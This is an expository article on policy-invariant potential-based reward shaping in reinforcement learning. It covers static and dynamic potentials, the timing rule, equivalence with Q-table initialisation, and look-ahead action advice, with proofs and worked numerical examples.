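# Policy-invariant reward shaping with changing potentials, action advice and several agents

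## What does potential-based shaping guarantee, and on what conditions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, when the agent scores a goal or reaches a destination. An agent that starts out acting at random may need a very long time to get its first one. In reward shaping, designers add a second reward for progress along the way. The agent learns from the sum of the two, but the designers still judge it by the original reward alone.

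An agent can do well on the sum of the task reward and an added reward but still do badly on the task. Potential-based reward shaping restricts the form of the added reward so that, under certain conditions, the best behaviour for the sum is also the best behaviour for the task.

### Decision processes and Q-values

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ (the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$), a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

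A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal of the agent, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts it, is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. In the discounted setting that sum is the return,

$$U = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1.

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. The Q-value under the best possible policy is $Q^*(s,a)$. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by picking the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state.

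Q-learning is an algorithm for estimating $Q^*$ without knowing the transition probabilities. The agent keeps a table with one entry per state-action pair. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate of the entry and the old one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference the agent closes. The table converges to $Q^*$ if the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often, the rewards are bounded, and both the learning rate and exploration shrink to zero, according to the summary in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012).

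### How a careless bonus goes wrong

The agent trains on $R + F$, where $F$ is the added reward, called the shaping reward. A bonus for doing something useful, which is an obvious choice of $F$, can change which policy is optimal.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot soccer player. Goals are rare, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The accumulated reward for touching the ball then outweighs the reward for scoring, so the robot "vibrates" against the ball without trying to score.

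The best-known case is an experiment in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In the first attempts, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal.

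*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of course slides, gives a small numerical version of the bicycle example. Four states lie in a row with a goal at the end. Each step forward or back has a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If each forward step also gets a bonus of 3, its reward becomes $-1+3=2$ while a step back still gives $-1$, so the rider gains 1 by going forward and back again. By repeating this enough times, the rider can collect more than the 100 available at the goal.

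A smaller bonus would fix this row, but the designer still wouldn't know how small the bonus must be in a task whose transitions nobody has written down.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that needs no such tuning. Attach a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state. Then pay the agent the discounted change in potential on each transition:

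$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ must be the discount factor that the agent uses for its return. The theorem then guarantees that the shaped and original tasks have the same set of optimal policies, whatever values the designer chose for $\Phi$. This property is called policy invariance.

If the four states in Klassen's row have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward step still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward step now receives an extra penalty of 3. A step forward and back gives a total reward of $-2$, the same as without shaping.

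The general proof takes a few lines. Follow the agent along any trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

The term $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ that the agent receives on arriving at $s_1$ cancels the term $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ that it pays on leaving. The same happens at $s_2$ and at every later state. This cancellation is telescoping. After $T$ steps two terms survive:

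$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is bounded and $\gamma < 1$, the boundary term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The total shaping reward over an infinite trajectory is therefore $-\Phi(s_0)$, which doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

Now average over all the trajectories that can follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each of them has lost the same $\Phi(s)$, so for any policy $\pi$

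$$Q^\pi_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The value of every action in a given state drops by the same amount, so the best action stays best, as does any action that tied with it.

Klassen's slides reach the same identity for the optimal values without infinite sums. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, $Q^*(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')]$, where the expectation runs over the possible next states. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation:

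$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = E\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of the Q-values. When $\gamma<1$, the equation has only one solution, so that solution is $Q^* - \Phi$.

Because the shift applies to every policy, near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum in the shaped task also falls 0.1 short in the original. This matters in practice because real training runs usually stop near the optimum rather than at it.

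Individual steps around a loop can earn positive shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, so it is not quite right to summarise the theorem as "going round in a loop earns no shaping reward", as people sometimes do. A whole loop can earn positive shaping reward too. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent stands still forever in a state with potential $-10$. Each step earns a shaping reward of $0.9\times(-10) + 10 = 1$, for a discounted total of 10. Every other policy that starts in that state also collects exactly $-\Phi(s_0) = 10$ in shaping reward over its lifetime, so looping gives the agent no advantage.

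The theorem's only restriction on $\Phi$ is that it be bounded. Even a random potential therefore preserves the optimal policy, but the theorem does not guarantee that shaping helps. The ideal potential is $\Phi(s) = V^*(s)$, the expected return from $s$ under the best policy. The shaped Q-value is then 0 for the best action in every state and negative for the others, so the agent has very little left to learn.

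Nobody knows $V^*$ in advance, but a rough guess is often available. Ng and colleagues tested a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, otherwise going in a random direction. They estimated $V^*$ as minus the distance to the goal, in grid steps, divided by 0.8. For a version where the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, they built the potential from the number of flags already collected.

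### What "necessary" means here

Ng and colleagues also showed in their 1999 paper that the potential form is necessary, a result readers often overstate. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

If $F$ is not potential-based, adding it changes the best policy for the worse in at least one task (a combination of transitions and task reward), but not necessarily in every task. Bahrpeyma also reads the clause this way, as a statement that no form other than potential-based shaping is safe for all transition dynamics.

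Suppose the rider in the row of states can also wait in place, for the usual reward of $-1$, and we add a bonus of 0.5 for waiting. Without discounting, potential-based shaping adds nothing for waiting, because $\Phi(s) - \Phi(s) = 0$, so this bonus is not potential-based. The best plan is still to ride straight to the goal, because waiting still loses 0.5 a step. But if the reward for every step were $-0.25$ instead, the same bonus would make waiting worth $+0.25$ a step forever, and the optimal rider would never move.

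A designer who knows enough about the task can safely use shaping rewards that are not potential-based. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result in this direction and characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of each task. Potential-based shaping is useful because its guarantee holds for all transition probabilities, and reinforcement learning is mostly used for tasks where the designer does not know them.

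### Shaping as a head start in the Q-table

The theorem compares two tasks and doesn't address how shaping affects an agent while it is still learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, in tabular learning, a potential fixed before learning begins (a static potential) has the same effect as a different choice of starting Q-values.

Wiewiora compared two Q-learners that learn from the same sequence of experiences. Learner $L$ starts with the table $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the shaping reward. Learner $L'$ starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives no shaping. He proved by induction that the total changes in the two tables since the start, $\Delta Q$ and $\Delta Q'$, are always equal.

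At the start both are zero. Suppose they are equal up to some point, and a new experience $(s,a,r,s')$ arrives. The bracket in $L$'s update is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q_0(s',a') + \Delta Q(s',a')\big) - Q_0(s,a) - \Delta Q(s,a)$$

and the bracket in $L'$'s update is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q_0(s',a') + \Phi(s') + \Delta Q'(s',a')\big) - Q_0(s,a) - \Phi(s) - \Delta Q'(s,a)$$

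Since $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every $a'$, it comes out of the maximum as $\gamma\Phi(s')$, and the two expressions are equal. Both learners change the entry by the same amount, so their tables differ by $\Phi(s)$ as long as they learn from the same data.

Whether they go on to *generate* the same data depends on how they choose actions. The tables differ by a constant within each state, so the learners behave identically if their rule for choosing actions ignores such a constant. Wiewiora calls rules of this kind advantage-based, and the common ones all qualify:

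- Greedy choice picks the action with the highest Q-value, and adding the same number to every entry does not change which one is highest.
- ε-greedy choice does the same except for a small fraction ε of random moves.
- Softmax choice picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. A constant $c$ multiplies every term by $e^{c/\tau}$, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

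A rule for choosing actions that depended on the absolute size of the Q-values would break the equivalence. For example, an agent that picked actions in direct proportion to their Q-values would, with values of 1 and 3, take the second action 75% of the time. Adding 10 to both values would lower this to about 54%.

Devlin and Kudenko attach the advantage-based condition to every proof about potential-based shaping, including the 1999 theorem. That seems too strong. The telescoping argument is about which policies are optimal, so it doesn't depend on how the agent picks its actions. The condition is needed for the claim that two learners act alike.

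The equivalence also shows why static shaping preserves the set of optimal policies. Under the convergence conditions above, Q-learning reaches the optimal values from any starting table, so adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial Q-values can change how learning proceeds but not the values it converges to. A poorly chosen potential can still make learning much slower by starting the Q-values too low. Wiewiora notes that in goal-directed tasks, Q-values that start below their optimal level can make the time to find the goal even once grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, that time stays polynomial when the values start too high.

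For tasks with discrete states, he advised initializing the table with $\Phi$ instead of adding a shaping reward. The result also holds for Sarsa, an algorithm similar to Q-learning, and for other methods that learn from the difference between successive estimates.

### What the proofs take for granted

The two results rest on five assumptions, and people who use shaping in practice break all of them:

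- **The potential is fixed.** Telescoping cancels what the agent receives on arriving at a state against what it pays on leaving. That works only if $\Phi$ gives the same number both times.
- **The potential depends on the state alone.** If it also depended on the action, different actions in one state would lose different amounts, and their order could change.
- **There is one agent.** Other agents that are learning make the transition probabilities drift, and in a stochastic game, where each agent has its own reward, there may be no single best policy to preserve.
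- **The boundary term is harmless.** In an endless discounted task, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ fades away. In an episode that stops after finitely many steps it does not, and the usual remedy is to set the potential of terminal states to zero.
- **Learning is exact and tabular.** Wiewiora's induction needs a separate entry for every state-action pair. A neural network has no such entries, and an update for one state shifts its estimates for others. The set of optimal policies is still the same, but nothing in either proof ensures that the network finds one.

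## Can the potential change while the agent is learning?

An agent's estimate of $V^*$, the ideal potential, improves as it learns, which is a natural reason to update the potential during training. Researchers were doing this well before anyone had proved it safe. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed dynamic shaping, one version of which learns a potential function during training.

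According to Devlin and Kudenko, Laud also held that the potential must converge before the agent can. This is intuitive, since it's hard to see how an agent could settle while its rewards keep changing. Most of the early methods with changing potentials made the potential stabilise first as a precaution. A 2008 method by Marek Grześ and Daniel Kudenko did not, and its agent still reached an optimal policy.

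In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko proved that a dynamic potential, one that can assign a state different values during learning, does not change the optimal policies even if it never converges, as long as the agent evaluates each state's potential on entering that state. Current work relies on this result. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for example, cites it to justify improving the potential throughout training.

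### The timing rule and the proof

Write $\Phi(s,t)$ for the potential of state $s$ at time $t$. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ becomes

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

where $t$ is the time at which the agent arrived in $s$ and $t'$ is the time at which it arrives in $s'$. The subtracted term therefore uses the potential that $s$ had on arrival, even if the designer has revised it since. In a program, the easiest way to follow the rule is to store the potential on arrival and subtract the stored number on departure. A revision then takes effect the next time the agent enters the state.

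The proof is the telescoping argument with a time stamp on every term. Take any trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ with arrival times $t_0, t_1, t_2, \dots$, and let $U$ be its return without shaping. With shaping, the return is

$$U_\Phi = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j\big(r_j + \gamma\Phi(s_{j+1},t_{j+1}) - \Phi(s_j,t_j)\big)$$

What the agent receives on arriving in $s_1$ and what it pays on leaving both use the potential at time $t_1$, so they cancel, and so does every later pair. Only the starting potential is left:

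$$U_\Phi = U - \Phi(s_0,t_0)$$

The agent received its potential for $s$ on arrival, before it picked an action, so the Q-values shift just as they do with a static potential:

$$Q^*_\Phi(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s,t)$$

The shaped values now change over time, but at any moment the values of all actions in a state have shifted by the same amount, so shaping doesn't change which action is best. Devlin and Kudenko apply the same calculation to each agent in a stochastic game to show that the Nash equilibria also stay the same.

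The cancellation works separately on every trajectory, regardless of how the potential's values were chosen. They can be random or even deliberately misleading.

The potentials do have to be bounded, and Bahrpeyma specifies that a single bound must cover all states and times. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and every potential grows by a factor of $1/0.9$ per step, so that a potential of 1 reaches about 194 after 50 steps. This growth exactly offsets the discounting, so the boundary term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T,t_T)$ does not shrink toward zero. The agent then has an incentive to be in some states rather than others at step $T$, however large $T$ is.

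### What happens when the two numbers differ

In this example, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the episode has three steps. The agent starts in a state with potential 2, moves to states with potentials 5 and then 1, and ends in a terminal state with potential 0. The table compares the shaping rewards under the timing rule with the rewards when the second state's potential changes from 5 to 3 while the agent is there, and the shaping reward for leaving subtracts the new value.

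| Step | Discount | Timing rule followed | Potential revised from 5 to 3 before departure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 − 5 = −4.1 | 0.9 × 1 − 3 = −2.1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Discounted sum | | −2 | −0.2 |

Under the rule, the sum is minus the potential of the starting state, as the proof requires. With the mismatch, the agent gains an extra $0.9\times(5-3) = 1.8$, because the shaping reward added a potential of 5 on arrival and later subtracted only 3.

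This is enough to change the best policy. If another route from the same start earns 1 more in task reward but passes through no revised state, the shaped agent will prefer the worse route, because the extra 1.8 in shaping reward outweighs the 1 it loses. In general, a mismatch rewards the agent for being in states whose potential falls while it is there.

The mistake is easy to make. It occurs constantly if a program updates the potential after every step and then computes $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ using the current potential for both terms. Revising the potential only between episodes avoids the problem, because the potential is then static within each episode.

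### Why no starting Q-table does the same job

Wiewiora showed that, for a static potential, adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial Q-values has the same effect as shaping. Devlin and Kudenko tried his proof by induction with a dynamic potential and found the step where it fails.

Let learner $L$ receive dynamic shaping, and let learner $L'$ receive none but start with the initial potentials $\Phi(s,t_0)$ added to its table. Both learn from the same experience. The first time they move from $s$ to a state $s'$ whose potential has changed, the update for $L$ contains $\gamma\Phi(s',t')$ and the update for $L'$ still contains $\gamma\Phi(s',t_0)$. The entry for the action they took therefore changes by different amounts in the two tables, and the gap is

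$$\alpha\gamma\big(\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s',t_0)\big)$$

The entries for the other actions in $s$ don't change. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential that has risen from 0 to 10, the action that leads to $s'$ gains 4.5 more in $L$'s table than in the table of $L'$. If another action is ahead by less than 4.5 in the table of $L'$, the two learners now prefer different actions.

Strictly, this rules out only one starting table. To argue that no table would work, Devlin and Kudenko point out that the changes in potential need not be known before learning begins. If two runs are identical until the designer raises the potential of $s'$ in one and lowers it in the other, the two shaped learners can have different preferences after the same further experience. A learner without shaping has the same table in both runs, whatever table it started with, so it can't match both shaped learners.

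One could reset the table at every revision, but that would throw away everything the agent has learned.

### The maze experiment

Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem on an agent in a deterministic grid maze whose shortest route from start to goal takes 41 steps. The agent received a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. The episode reset if the agent hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

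They compared an agent without shaping to agents with two kinds of potential, neither of which ever settles:

- In the uniform variant, every state the agent entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50.
- In the misleading variant, the random potential lay between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, so states further away tended to have higher potentials.

All agents used tabular Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.05 and ε-greedy action selection. The share of random moves fell linearly from 40% to zero over the first 500 episodes. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes, and Devlin and Kudenko repeated every experiment 100 times.

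All three kinds of agent learned the 41-step route. The shaped agents took longer, as expected, since their potentials carried no useful information. The uniform potential was the worst case for this maze because getting round a wall sometimes means moving away from the goal. Devlin and Kudenko called this the first published example of an agent converging under a shaping reward that was known not to converge.

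The proof assumes discounted returns over an endless trajectory, so it doesn't cover this experiment. The maze used $\gamma = 1$ and episodes that end, so the boundary term isn't discounted toward zero.

The goal's potential therefore matters. In the misleading variant it is 0, because the goal's distance to itself is 0. In the uniform variant, Devlin and Kudenko mention no exception for the goal, so it presumably received a random number between 0 and 50 like every other state. This adds 25 on average to every episode that reaches the goal, whatever the route. An episode that hits the step limit also ends in a state with an average potential of 25, so the leftover adds noise but favours no policy.

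That is due more to luck than to design. Devlin (2013) later showed in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the leftover term can change how the policies rank if different actions lead to different final states. He recommended the usual remedy, setting terminal potentials to zero.

The maze is also only a mild test of a potential that never settles, because the potential's average stays fixed in both variants. Over many visits, Q-learning averages out the random part of the rewards, so drawing a fresh random potential on each visit has roughly the same long-run effect on the Q-table as a static potential equal to the average. In the uniform variant the average is 25 everywhere, so the expected shaping reward for a step is $25 - 25 = 0$, but the agent has to learn through noise of up to 50 points either way on a step whose ordinary reward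 is $-1$. In the misleading variant the average is half the distance to the goal, so on average a step away from the goal earns about half a point and a step towards it loses about half a point. A potential whose average drifts over thousands of episodes would be a harder test.

### The decision problem and the learner's table

A potential that changes during learning is harder to handle because the theorem is about which actions are best in the shaped task, but the learner chooses actions using the values in its table, some of which may be out of date.

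Suppose a state offers two actions that both end the episode, $a$ with a task reward of 10 and $b$ with a task reward of 8. The terminal potential is 0, so the shaped reward is the task reward minus the state's current potential. For simplicity, let the learning rate be 1, so that each entry in the table equals the last shaped reward for that action.

| What the agent does | Potential of the state | Entry for $a$ | Entry for $b$ |
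| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tries both actions | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Tries $b$ after the potential falls to 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Tries $a$ again | 0 | 10 | 8 |

In the middle row the agent prefers $b$, although $a$ is better in both the original and the shaped task. The entry for $a$ still includes the old offset of 5, while the entry for $b$ includes the new offset of 0. Trying $a$ once more corrects the ranking, but a greedy agent will not try it. If exploration has already ended, as it had in the second half of the maze experiment, the mistake can be permanent.

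Devlin and Kudenko say that such differences in ranking are only temporary for a single agent, provided the standard conditions for convergence hold. Their proof doesn't establish this. The standard convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes that the reward for a given transition always comes from the same distribution, and a changing potential violates that assumption. They did prove that the correct ranking never changes. Whether a particular agent finds that ranking depends on how fast the potential changes and how often the agent retries each action.

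One might try to fix the table directly. When the potential of a state falls from 5 to 0, add 5 to all of that state's entries, so that none of them carries an old offset. This does remove the error, but it also removes the point of revising the potential. Suppose that revisions happen only between episodes, and write $W(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is the current potential. The correction keeps $W$ unchanged at each revision, and between revisions the shaped update becomes

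$$W(s,a) \leftarrow W(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\max_{a'}W(s',a') - W(s,a)\right]$$

This is ordinary Q-learning without shaping. With greedy, ε-greedy or softmax action selection, the agent would behave as if the designer had set the starting table once and never changed the potential afterwards. In tabular learning, then, a revised potential steers the agent only because some entries reflect the new potential before others do, and this lag also causes the temporary errors.

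### Must the potential converge for the Q-values to converge?

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024) restate the older view more carefully in *A Variance Minimization Approach to Temporal-Difference Learning*. They write, without proof, that the 2012 result requires the potential to converge, and that otherwise the Q-values "are not guaranteed to converge".

The statement about Q-values is correct but incomplete. In a variant of the two-action example, each entry is the average of all past shaped rewards for its action. The potential is 0 for the first 10 tries of each action, 5 for the next 100, 0 for the next 1,000, and so on. The average offset swings between about 0.5 and 4.5 forever, so the entries never converge.

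The theorem still doesn't require the potential to converge, because it is about the decision problem. The agent can also behave well without convergence. As long as it tries $a$ and $b$ equally often during each stretch, their entries rise and fall together and $a$ stays 2 points ahead. The Q-values can settle too, because fresh random potentials like those in the maze average out if the learning rate shrinks suitably. Convergence does make learning easier, because once the potential has converged, the agent faces an ordinary static shaping problem.

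Chen and colleagues' algorithms keep a running estimate $\omega$ of the average learning error and subtract it from each error before updating, which has the same effect as shifting every reward by a constant. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that adding a constant $c$ to every reward is equivalent to shaping with the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. Chen and colleagues use this equivalence to treat $\omega$ as a dynamic potential.

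However, their formula uses the current value $\omega_t$ for both the departure and the arrival term:

$$\gamma\frac{\omega_t}{\gamma-1} - \frac{\omega_t}{\gamma-1} = \omega_t$$

The timing rule would need $\omega_{t+1}$ in the arrival term, since the agent will subtract that number on its next step. The two versions differ by an amount proportional to $\omega_{t+1}-\omega_t$, which disappears once $\omega$ converges. Convergence matters to their argument because their construction breaks the timing rule until then; dynamic potentials don't need to converge in general. In their tabular experiments, on a maze and a cliff-walking task, all the algorithms reached the optimal policy.

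### What may the potential depend on?

In practice, the potential usually changes because of something that happened in training, although the notation $\Phi(s,t)$ suggests that it depends on a clock. In the August 2026 preprint, Bahrpeyma separates five cases according to what drives the change. Bahrpeyma makes clear that this analysis comes from the preprint, not from the 2012 theorem.

| What the potential depends on | Example | Where a guarantee can hold, according to Bahrpeyma |
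| --- | --- | --- |
| A clock | A schedule fixed in advance | States paired with the time |
| A summary statistic that follows its own Markov process | Visit counts, or a belief about something hidden | States paired with the statistic |
| The learner's own parameters | Current value estimates, stored experience or the current policy | Only a much larger space that includes the learner |
| The full history, with no adequate summary | Anything that depends on every past step | Whole histories instead of states |
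| Later information | An arrival potential recomputed from data the agent collected afterwards | Nowhere, because the paired terms no longer match |

Designers who want shaping to fade out over time might multiply the whole shaping reward by a weight that falls at every step. If the weight falls from 1 to 0.9 while the agent is in a state with potential 10, shaping adds 10 to the agent's reward when it enters the state but subtracts only 9 when it leaves. The weight has to multiply the potential instead, so that the two amounts match.

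Later information can produce the same kind of mismatch when an agent learns again from stored transitions and the program recomputes only one of the two potentials.

In the preprint, Bahrpeyma is strictest about potentials that depend on the learner's own parameters, writing that invariance in the original task then "does not follow and should not be claimed". This matters because using the agent's value estimates as the potential is one of the most natural ways to approximate $V^*$.

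The warning seems too strong if it is about returns, because the shaping terms telescope on each trajectory separately, however the potentials were produced. If the potentials are bounded and the same potential value is added when the agent arrives in a state and subtracted when it leaves, shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s_0,t_0)$ from the return of every policy from a given start. This holds even when the potential comes from the agent's own value estimates.

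The warning is right about the learning problem. The same state and action can have different shaped values depending on what the learner has stored, so the shaped task is no longer an MDP over the original states. The Bellman equation over those states, and the Q-learning convergence theorem that relies on it, don't apply without modification. A designer who uses value estimates as the potential still knows that the best policy hasn't changed, but needs a separate argument that the agent will learn it.

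## How does look-ahead advice steer actions without changing the best policy?

A potential on states shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but it also prevents a designer from using the potential to recommend a particular action.

Suppose an agent reaches a junction for the first time, with every Q-value at zero. The designer has given the room on the left a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. The agent still turns left or right at random, because its Q-values for the two actions are equal. If it goes left, the shaping reward is 9 (with $\gamma = 0.9$), and with a learning rate of 0.5 the Q-value for "left" rises to 4.5. The agent prefers left only after this update. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same delay, in which the potential affects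 the choice between actions once the agent has seen the transition.

Even with the ideal state potential $V^*$, an agent whose table starts at zero has to try the bad actions to learn that their shaped values are negative.

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, met a version of this problem with human advisers. People watched an agent and pressed buttons to approve or disapprove of its actions, and a program fitted a model $\hat H(s,a)$ to predict their feedback. Knox and Stone tested eight ways of giving this model to a reinforcement learner. The one that had the least influence used the highest predicted approval of any action in a state as that state's potential. Knox and Stone suggest that the feedback contained information about which action was better in a given state, but little about which states were better.

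### A potential for each action

Recommending an action by simply adding a bonus to its reward can change the best policy because, as *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, such a bonus doesn't telescope.

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead attached a potential $\Phi(s,a)$ to each state-action pair. This is potential-based advice. They proposed two ways of turning the potential into a reward, which they compared in a gridworld. Look-ahead advice uses the next state and action:

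$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

Look-back advice uses the previous state and action instead.

Look-ahead advice resembles ordinary potential-based shaping, but its shaping reward doesn't fit the definition of a reward in an MDP. An MDP reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, while this one also depends on $a'$, the action the agent will choose next. Two agents can make the same move from $s$ to $s'$ and receive different rewards because they plan to do different things in $s'$. The reward therefore depends on the policy the agent is evaluating, as *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) also notes.

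The 1999 theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover such a reward.

### Why plain greedy choice fails

To see what look-ahead advice does to the Q-values, fix a policy $\pi$ and follow it from state $s_0$ after a first action $a_0$. The discounted sum of the advice telescopes as before:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1},a_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k,a_k)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T,a_T) - \Phi(s_0,a_0)$$

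The boundary term vanishes under the same conditions as for state potentials, and averaging over trajectories gives

$$Q^\pi_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$$

The amount subtracted now differs between actions, so their order can change. In the next table, action $a$ is better and the adviser correctly recommends it.

| | Action $a$ | Action $b$ | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
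| True value | 1.0 | 0.8 | $a$ |
| Advice $\Phi$ | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Shaped value | 0.5 | 0.8 | $b$ |
| Shaped value plus advice | 1.0 | 0.8 | $a$ |

An agent that learns the shaped values perfectly and picks the highest one takes the worse action. If the adviser had wrongly recommended $b$, with advice of 0 and 0.5, the shaped values would be 1.0 and 0.3, and the agent would choose correctly. Choosing greedily from the shaped values thus makes the agent act against the advice.

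The remedy is to add the potential back when choosing an action:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)\big]$$

This is the biased greedy policy. The name is a little misleading, because when the shaped values are accurate, the "bias" removes a distortion, so the agent compares actions by their true values.

Intuitively, the correction restores a shaping term that the Q-value leaves out. When the agent chooses $a'$ in $s'$, the choice adds $\gamma\Phi(s',a')$ to the previous step's reward and subtracts $\Phi(s',a')$ from the current step's reward. These terms cancel after discounting, but the Q-value of $a'$ covers only rewards from the current step onwards, so it includes only the subtraction. Adding $\Phi(s',a')$ to the Q-value offsets that subtraction.

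*Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes uniform advice, which gives all actions in a state the same potential, from nonuniform advice, which does not. Uniform advice is a state potential, so the agent can choose actions greedily. The correction is needed only for nonuniform advice, the only kind that favors some actions over others.

Look-ahead advice changes both the reward and action selection, and the change to action selection compensates for the change to the reward. Bahrpeyma writes that to remain sound, action-dependent advice must modify action selection "rather than the reward", which is slightly inaccurate for this method.

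### Advice as a starting table

Wiewiora proved that shaping with a static state potential has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial Q-values. It can be proved in the same way that look-ahead advice has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s,a)$ to them.

Let learner $L$ start with the table $Q_0(s,a)$, receive look-ahead advice and choose actions by the biased rule. Let learner $L'$ start with $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s,a)$, receive no advice and choose actions in the usual way. Both use Q-learning on the same experience. Let $\Delta Q$ and $\Delta Q'$ be the total changes in their tables, which are both zero at the start.

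Suppose the changes are still equal when a new experience $(s,a,r,s')$ arrives. Let $a^*$ be the action in $s'$ with the highest sum of Q-value and potential in $L$'s table, and use it as the next action in the advice. The bracket in $L$'s update is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s',a^*) - \Phi(s,a) + \gamma\big(Q_0(s',a^*) + \Delta Q(s',a^*)\big) - Q_0(s,a) - \Delta Q(s,a)$$

The two terms for $a^*$ add up to the largest sum in $s'$, so this equals

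$$r + \gamma\max_{b}\big[Q_0(s',b) + \Phi(s',b) + \Delta Q(s',b)\big] - \big[Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s,a) + \Delta Q(s,a)\big]$$

Since $\Delta Q = \Delta Q'$ so far, this is the bracket in the update of $L'$. Both learners therefore change the entry by the same amount, which completes the induction.

In the proof for state potentials, $\Phi(s')$ could be moved outside the maximum because it was the same for every action. An action potential can differ between actions, so it has to stay inside, where it affects which action attains the maximum.

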